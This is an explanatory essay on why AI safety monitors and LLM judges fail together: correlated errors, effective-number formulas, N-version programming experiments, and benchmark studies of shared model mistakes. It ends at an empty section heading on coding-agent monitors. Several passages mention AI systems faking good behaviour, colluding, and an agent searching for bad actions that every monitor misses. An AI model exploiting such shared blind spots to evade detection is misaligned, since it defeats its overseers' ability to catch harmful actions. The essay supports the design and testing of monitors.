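Many monitors give a score for how suspicious an action looks. The developer can average the scores and stop the action if the average exceeds a threshold. Averaging can catch an action that several monitors score as mildly suspicious but none would flag alone. It can also miss a problem that only one monitor detects, because scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 average only 0.37.

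Averaging works by cancelling random errors. Suppose that n scores each have an error with variance σ² (a measure of its typical size) and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

Suppose n monitors each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The variance never falls below rσ² when the errors are positively correlated, because averaging cannot cancel an error that all the monitors make together.

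The effective number of monitors is the number of independent monitors whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.47, three monitors are worth 1.54 independent ones, ten are worth 1.90, and an unlimited number are worth at most 1/r ≈ 2.11. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten language-model judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The scores in *RoPoLL* (2026) were more strongly correlated, so the limit for an unlimited number was between 1.4 and 2.0.

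This number measures only how much averaging reduces variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for ordinary errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It does not give the joint miss rate either. In the example above, the three monitors are equivalent to 1.54 independent ones, but they jointly miss 5.01% of bad actions, rather than 0.1^1.54, or 2.9%.

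### Condorcet's jury theorem

The belief that a large group must be reliable has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, and that the votes are independent. As an odd-sized group grows, the probability that its majority is right increases and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

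The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to p, and so above 1/2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still share misleading evidence, concepts or working conditions. These common causes usually make their errors positively correlated, so their votes are not independent. The same applies to monitors that run separately but learned from similar data.

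Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion for very large groups can survive correlated votes, provided that the average covariance between voters is small enough. A standard inequality shows why. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most

variance of the share of correct votes / (p − 1/2)².

In a large group, this variance is close to the average covariance between two voters. With p = 0.9 and an average covariance of 0.001, the majority is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. If the covariance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so does this limit. In the monitor example, the average covariance stays at 0.043 and a majority misses at least 5% of bad actions, however many monitors there are.

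Condorcet's theorem also has a version for votes that are independent once the common causes are known. It requires every voter to be right more than half the time under each possible set of common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is rarely plausible, because some circumstances mislead nearly everyone. For example, the monitors are always wrong inside a shared blind spot, even though they are 90% accurate overall.

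### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone used language models as monitors. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method is expensive because each version costs about as much as the first, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with it again.

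The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

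Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed at once. Based on their individual failure rates, only about 127 inputs would have had more than one failure if the programs had failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

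About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases too.

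Differences in background did not prevent such coincidences. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the numbers may not apply to large industrial systems. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application and say that N-version programming may still work. Its supporters disputed the experiment anyway, which led to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result is strong evidence against assuming without testing that versions fail independently, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

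### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of these programs that fail on it. If two programmers work separately, each program fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

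probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Failures are therefore correlated whenever difficulty varies, even if the programmers share only the task.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected of independent coins, because one coin landing tails makes the 60% condition more likely.

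Even moderate variation in difficulty across inputs can require many more versions. In another of their examples, all programs are correct on about 99% of inputs, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula predicts 5. They chose this distribution for illustration because they had no measurements of real difficulty.

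The same model applies to monitors if θ, the difficulty of a bad action, is the chance that a monitor of a given kind misses it. In the earlier example, θ is 1 for 5% of bad actions and 0.053 for the rest. The correlation between two monitors' misses is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), which is again 0.47.

A different pattern of difficulty can produce the same correlation but a very different joint miss rate. Suppose that difficulty varies gradually, so that the share of bad actions with difficulty at most θ is θ^(1/9). Each monitor still misses 10%, and each pair still has a correlation of 0.47, but n monitors jointly miss a share of 1/(1 + 9n). This is 3.6% for three monitors, 1.1% for ten and 0.1% for a hundred. Extra monitors keep helping because no bad action is invisible to all of them. Measuring only pairs of monitors cannot distinguish the two situations, so a developer has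 to measure the joint miss rate of the whole group.

Majority voting also becomes less reliable as versions are added on inputs that more than half of all possible programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three is wrong with probability 65%, and a vote among very many is almost always wrong. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which seven versions do better than any other number, because with more than seven the losses on very hard inputs outweigh the gains on easier ones. Under the any-flag rule, by contrast, adding a monitor can increase the number of false alarms but not the number of misses.

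They also give a condition under which majority voting helps on average. For any margin, inputs whose difficulty is below 1/2 by that margin must be at least as common as those above 1/2 by the same margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes essentially the same condition, applied to voters' competence, as a more realistic basis for a jury theorem.

### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

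Eckhardt and Lee assume that every programmer works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the developer impose different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and for one program from method A and one from method B,

probability that both fail = (average of θ_A × average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

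Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs, one built with each method, can do better together than if they failed independently.

Suppose that half of all bad actions involve code and half involve messages. Type A monitors miss 18% of the bad code and 2% of the bad messages, and type B monitors do the reverse, so every monitor misses 10% overall. If misses are independent within each category, two type A monitors both miss (0.18² + 0.02²)/2 = 1.64% of bad actions, while a pair with one of each type both miss 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36%. If misses were independent across all bad actions, any two monitors would both miss 1%.

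Pairing monitors that use different methods helps only if the benefit of the difference outweighs any loss of accuracy. Suppose a type A monitor's partner misses 15% of bad code and 60% of bad messages. The two still find different kinds of action hard, but together they miss 1.95% of bad actions, more than two type A monitors would. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this point about software, where developers seldom know how good each method is on each kind of input.

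Littlewood and Miller prove that if the methods are equally good and one correct version is enough, it is best to use all the methods as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. For monitors, the any-flag rule is the equivalent of needing only one correct version. No such simple advice holds for two-out-of-three voting, where a mixture of methods can be worse than a single method.

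Negative covariance is possible in theory but has little empirical support. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the Knight and Leveson data show a positive correlation, and a negative one appeared only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Even when the correlation is positive, a mixed pair should on average beat a pair made by one method, as long as the methods differ and are equally reliable.

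Testing can make each version of a program more reliable but also make the versions more alike. It tends to remove faults that cause frequent failures, and teams that use similar tests may be left with similar faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off. Developers who correct several monitors with the same set of known failures could also leave them with similar faults.

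### Redundancy without independence

Extra versions can be useful even when their failures are not independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three from their programs. On average, two-out-of-three voting was about ten times as reliable as a single program. In an earlier experiment, a second version masked about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone. Similarly, in the monitor example, adding a second monitor with the same 5% blind spot still removes almost half of the misses.

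These are averages, and a particular group can do worse. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Six programs in the collection never failed, but two faulty programs can outvote a perfect one. A developer with one excellent monitor should therefore check that adding weaker monitors to a vote does not make the result less reliable than that monitor alone.

It is harder to establish how reliable a given group is. Measuring each monitor's miss rate on a few hundred examples and multiplying the results assumes that the misses are independent, which is the assumption that needs testing. Measuring the group directly takes far more data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.1% requires about 4,600 tests without failure. To support the figure of 0.1% for the three monitors, a developer would need to test them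 on about 4,600 bad actions of the kind expected in use, and each action would have to be caught by at least one monitor.

For safety-critical software with much stricter reliability targets, the necessary tests can take impossibly long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that, at such low failure rates, experiments cannot establish that separately developed versions of a program fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

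### Shared failure modes among AI safety techniques

The same reasoning applies to combinations of other safety measures. Defence in depth means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives an example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, it is still 10%.

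A shared condition can remove most of the benefit even if failures do not always coincide. Suppose there are ten techniques, and a 10% chance of a condition under which each fails with probability 80%. Otherwise, each fails with probability 2.2%. Each technique still fails about 10% of the time, but the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1 × 0.8^10, or 1.1%. That is roughly 100 million times higher than if the failures were independent.

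Dung and Mai look for such conditions in seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer;
- AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge;
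- representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and their combined work then trains a stronger one.

They judge whether each technique is vulnerable to seven general conditions they call failure modes. The table lists the techniques they mark as vulnerable and omits three entries they mark as unclear.

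| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
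| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and human feedback has five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this to the standard training process all three rely on. Using all three together may therefore add little protection against those failures. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, so they look like a better combination. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, or that the two techniques are compatible.

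The analysis consists of theoretical judgements, not measurements, and some are unsettled. For example, the discussion of iterated amplification treats deception and collusion as possible problems, while the summary table marks the technique as safe from both. A shared failure mode also doesn't indicate how likely each technique is to fail. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to collusion, yet one may fail rarely and the other almost always.

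Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing ones. This can be right, because adding the monitor that misses half of all bad actions halved the joint miss rate, while adding another 90% accurate monitor made almost no difference. That advantage depended on the weaker monitor's misses being independent of the blind spot. A developer would have to confirm this by testing the weaker monitor on actions that the others miss.

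## How often language models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions, because testing several monitors on thousands of bad actions is expensive. Public leaderboards already record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so researchers can count the mistakes that two models share.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of similarity is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. But this share rises with accuracy even if the models have no tendency to fail together. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions, because both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 of them. With 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

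Researchers correct for this in two ways. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models get wrong and count how often the two choose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues keep all the questions but subtract the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. Their measure is called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

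observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

Here p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives to option o, and a₁ is the average probability it gives to the right answer. The first term of the expected agreement is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming each spreads its wrong answers evenly. Independent models score 0, models that always agree approach 1, and models that agree less often than chance predicts score below 0.

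Suppose two models answer two questions with options A and B. The right answer is A for the first question and B for the second.

| | Question 1: A, B | Question 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The probability of agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, an average of 0.61. Each model assigns the right answer an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The score is (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.21. An older measure based only on whether each model's top choice is right would give 1, because both models choose A both times, even though the second model is less certain.

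The two corrections can rank pairs of models in opposite orders. In the next example, every model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 10 wrong. For each question, a model gives one option a probability of 1 and the others 0.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Of these, same wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 82% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 80% | 100% |
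| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.44 | 0 |

The models in pair B fail on the same question exactly as often as expected by chance, yet when both are wrong, they agree more often than the other pair. This agreement rate shows whether two models choose the same wrong answer, but not how often they fail together. It would be useless for monitors that only flag an action or let it pass, because two such monitors always agree when both are wrong.

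### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would if their wrong answers were random. Sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more on Helm and 5 points more on HuggingFace. Choosing a model from another developer therefore removes only part of the similarity,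 and that reduction may be lost if the model is more accurate.

Models from different brands may also be very similar. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so errors may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows how little a second model's opinion can help when models tend to make the same judgements.

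Models can also agree on a wrong answer because it is close to the right one. Suppose two models each rule out the most absurd of three wrong options and, when they err, choose at random between the other two. They will give the same answer on about half of the questions they both get wrong, instead of a third, although neither has influenced the other. More accurate models probably rule out more options, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

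Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for how attractive each question's wrong answers were, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they estimated this attractiveness from the other 36. The pair still gave the same wrong answer more often than the estimate predicted, with an average score between about 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Attractive wrong answers therefore don't fully explain the agreement, but the score doesn't separate a shared preference for certain wrong answers from a tendency to fail on the same questions.

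The multiple-choice format can itself create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions.

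### More capable models are more alike

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared each model with those from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The rise appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most Big-Bench Hard tasks.

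Strong models make most of their errors on hard questions, which every model might get wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Similarity stayed about the same across the groups, rising slightly for the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The check is imperfect because it measures difficulty for all 130 models together, and different questions may be hard for the strongest models.

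The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for this tuning. They also compared transformers with Falcon3 Mamba, which has a different architecture. Its developer also makes a transformer of the same size, so the comparison can partly separate the effects of developer and architecture.

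| Pair | κ before instruction tuning | κ after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and another developer's transformer | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and another developer's transformer | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging. Replacing Falcon's transformer with its Mamba model more than halved similarity to the other developers' models. However, this is only one Mamba model, and its training may also differ from the transformer's. Instruction-tuned pairs of models were more alike than the corresponding untuned pairs in every comparison.

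### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors can distort a model's judgement of another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They separately measured how similar each model was to each judge, using multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity.

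Much of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Excluding a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

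Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

### Larger training gains from a different supervisor

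Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, a larger student model learns from a smaller supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The supervisors had already trained on the tasks, so they started out more accurate than the students. The students tended to improve more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

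| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues compared the supervisor with the student trained on correct labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and this student got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. It was right only about 12% of the time when both of the others were wrong, so it had learned something from the supervisor that it would otherwise have missed. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, it was right 71.9% of the time, mostly because of knowledge the student already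 had.

These results are correlations. To show that similarity causes biased judging or smaller training gains, researchers would have to make one model less similar to another without reducing its ability, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured β, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, using a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. Voting and routing (sending each question to the model predicted to do best) both select one of the models' answers. Both fail when every answer is wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

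| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β, with 95% interval | Best single model | Limit, 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0 to 3%) | 84.6% | 100% |

The zero in the last row comes largely from the multiple-choice format. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong on a given question would be less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had five language models grade the answers, every model failed the same 10 questions (12.7%). Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look much safer than it would be on open-ended work.

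All the models also failed together more often than we would predict from the pairwise correlations. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics questions, but they all failed on about 2.5 times as many. Its predictions were accurate for random pairs of models, but it underestimated joint failures by more as the groups grew. We would expect this pattern if every model fails on the same few questions, as with the shared blind spot in the three-monitor example.

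The estimate of β rests on few questions, and errors in the answer key would raise it, because models that gave the right answer would be counted as failing. If five of the 17 questions were faulty, removing them would reduce β from 5.2% to 3.7%. On the other hand, 67 models is an unusually large group. If a developer used only three of them, their joint failure rate on the same questions would be at least as high, and probably higher.

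In practice, voting and routing fell well short of the limit. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a smaller pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. A trained router was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, and three other routers did no better than that model. It was apparently hard to predict from a question which model would answer it correctly.

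Monitors under the any-flag rule avoid this difficulty, because the developer doesn't need to know which monitor is right.

### Three forecasters worth little more than one

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated. Each model estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and its error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

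With the formula for the effective number of monitors, the three models are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3.)

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the shared error comes from events that nobody could have predicted. For example, three forecasters who each give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads are forecasting as well as possible. Their errors still have a correlation of 1, because all three are off by half in the same direction on every toss.

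Human forecasters' accuracy allows a rough correction. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better. The three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the Metaculus community scored 0.084. The correction assumes that the community's forecasts were perfect and that its whole score came from unpredictable events.

1. After subtracting each model's average bias, the models' error variance averages about 0.163.
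2. With a correlation of 0.77, two models share about 0.125 of this.
3. Subtracting 0.084 for unpredictable events leaves a variance of 0.079, of which the models share 0.041.
4. The corrected correlation is 0.041/0.079 ≈ 0.52, which makes the three models worth about 1.5 forecasters.

The true correlation is probably between 0.52 and 0.77. The community must have made some errors, so 0.084 is too much to subtract. The models also answered in 2025 about events as old as 2019, so their training data may have included some outcomes that the community could not have known. Unpredictability therefore explains part of the correlation, but the models still share substantial error.

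All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The correlation also omits this shared bias, because it measures only variation around each model's own average. Averaging the three forecasts would still leave a bias of about 11 points.

### Current models and faulty labels

In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges that choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for judges, they were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. In both tests, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

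Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini judges. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a much weaker open-weight judge. Adjusting for each pair's difficulty for the open-weight judges left the correlation among frontier judges almost unchanged on RewardBench and reduced it slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF.

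Faulty labels could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that three strong judges each make independent errors on 4% of the pairs. Each judge would appear to be wrong about 7.7% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, although their real errors are uncorrelated. A weak judge with a true accuracy of 68% would have a correlation of only 0.10 with each strong one.

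When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels to test the effect of label noise, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the ten open-weight judges, whose own errors far outnumber the faulty labels. For judges that are 92% accurate, a few bad labels could account for much of the apparent error. This does not show that RewardBench has that many faulty labels, but someone would have to recheck the pairs that all three frontier judges got "wrong" before treating 0.56 as a measure of shared blind spots.

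In another test, an audit found that wrong labels were not the main cause of the shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models to estimate 529 quantities, which also avoids the peculiarities of multiple choice. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After removing this common trend, the average errors of two models on the same question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. The audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

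In the same experiment, thirty answers from a single model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, compared with about 1.65 if they had come from different models.

### From wrong answers to missed actions

These figures for wrong exam answers are hard to apply to missed bad actions. Monitors, unlike exam questions, have a threshold that developers can adjust. Lowering it makes a monitor miss fewer bad actions and raise more false alarms, and may change which misses it shares with other monitors. A model may also know that an action is harmful but fail to notice it in a long record of ordinary ones, whereas an exam question directs the model to the problem.

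An agent trying to avoid detection can look for actions that every monitor misses, much as the attackers in Go looked for positions that the engine misjudged. Exam questions don't adapt to the models in this way, so a low correlation between models' errors on them is weak evidence about how a group of monitors would do against such an agent. No formula converts any of these similarity scores into the rate at which all the monitors would miss the same action.

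Tieman and Markou found a possible way for developers to choose which monitors to test together, using ordinary text and no answer key. They measured how much better a compression program could shorten two models' responses together than separately, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. Excess agreement on wrong answers across ten benchmarks was about half as high among the pairs that differed most by this measure as among the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no predictive value. The result is a correlation among existing models, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing pairs this way makes a group more reliable.

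## What mixed panels of judges and monitors catch, and what makes them fail together

A varied panel of language models usually grades or monitors slightly better than a single model. Most of the evidence comes from cases where nobody was trying to get past the panel, and the advantage can disappear when a model is trained to pass it. Agents that would otherwise fail independently can also fail together if they interact.

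### Panels of judges against one large judge

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4, then the usual choice for grading other models' answers, with a panel of three smaller models from different developers. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was right. The panel then voted. The table shows agreement with human graders on three sets of questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

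| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost one-seventh to one-eighth as much, but little of this gain came from combining models. The panel was at most 0.014 better than its best member, and on HotpotQA it was slightly worse than Haiku alone. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions also depended on its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised the score to 0.725. The result is therefore clearer evidence that a grader need not be large than that variety helps.

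Variety did more to reduce favouritism. On one set of harder questions, each model that served as a judge rated itself higher than any other judge did. Verga and colleagues also compared each judge's estimate of a model's accuracy with the human graders' estimate. The gap between the two varied least for the panel, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Each panel member overrated a different model more than the other judges did, so their biases partly cancelled.

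Combining the scores of a mixed panel does not remove a bias that all its judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded diagnoses that ten models had made for 300 hospital patients. Each judge worked separately, without knowing which model had written a diagnosis. The three judges agreed so closely that taking the median instead of the average made little difference, but they consistently graded more strictly than human experts. Comparing the judges with one another could not have revealed this bias. The researchers later adjusted the panel's scores using 300 expert grades.

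Adding judges helps less than choosing them well. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on three sets of questions about whether one statement follows from another. The researchers also formed panels of five and seven from the most accurate judges, then replaced at most two members with judges that made different errors. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The replacements helped because the strong judges had largely duplicated one another. The gains are small, and finding the right replacements requires a set of questions with known answers.

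### Sixteen models as monitors of coding agents

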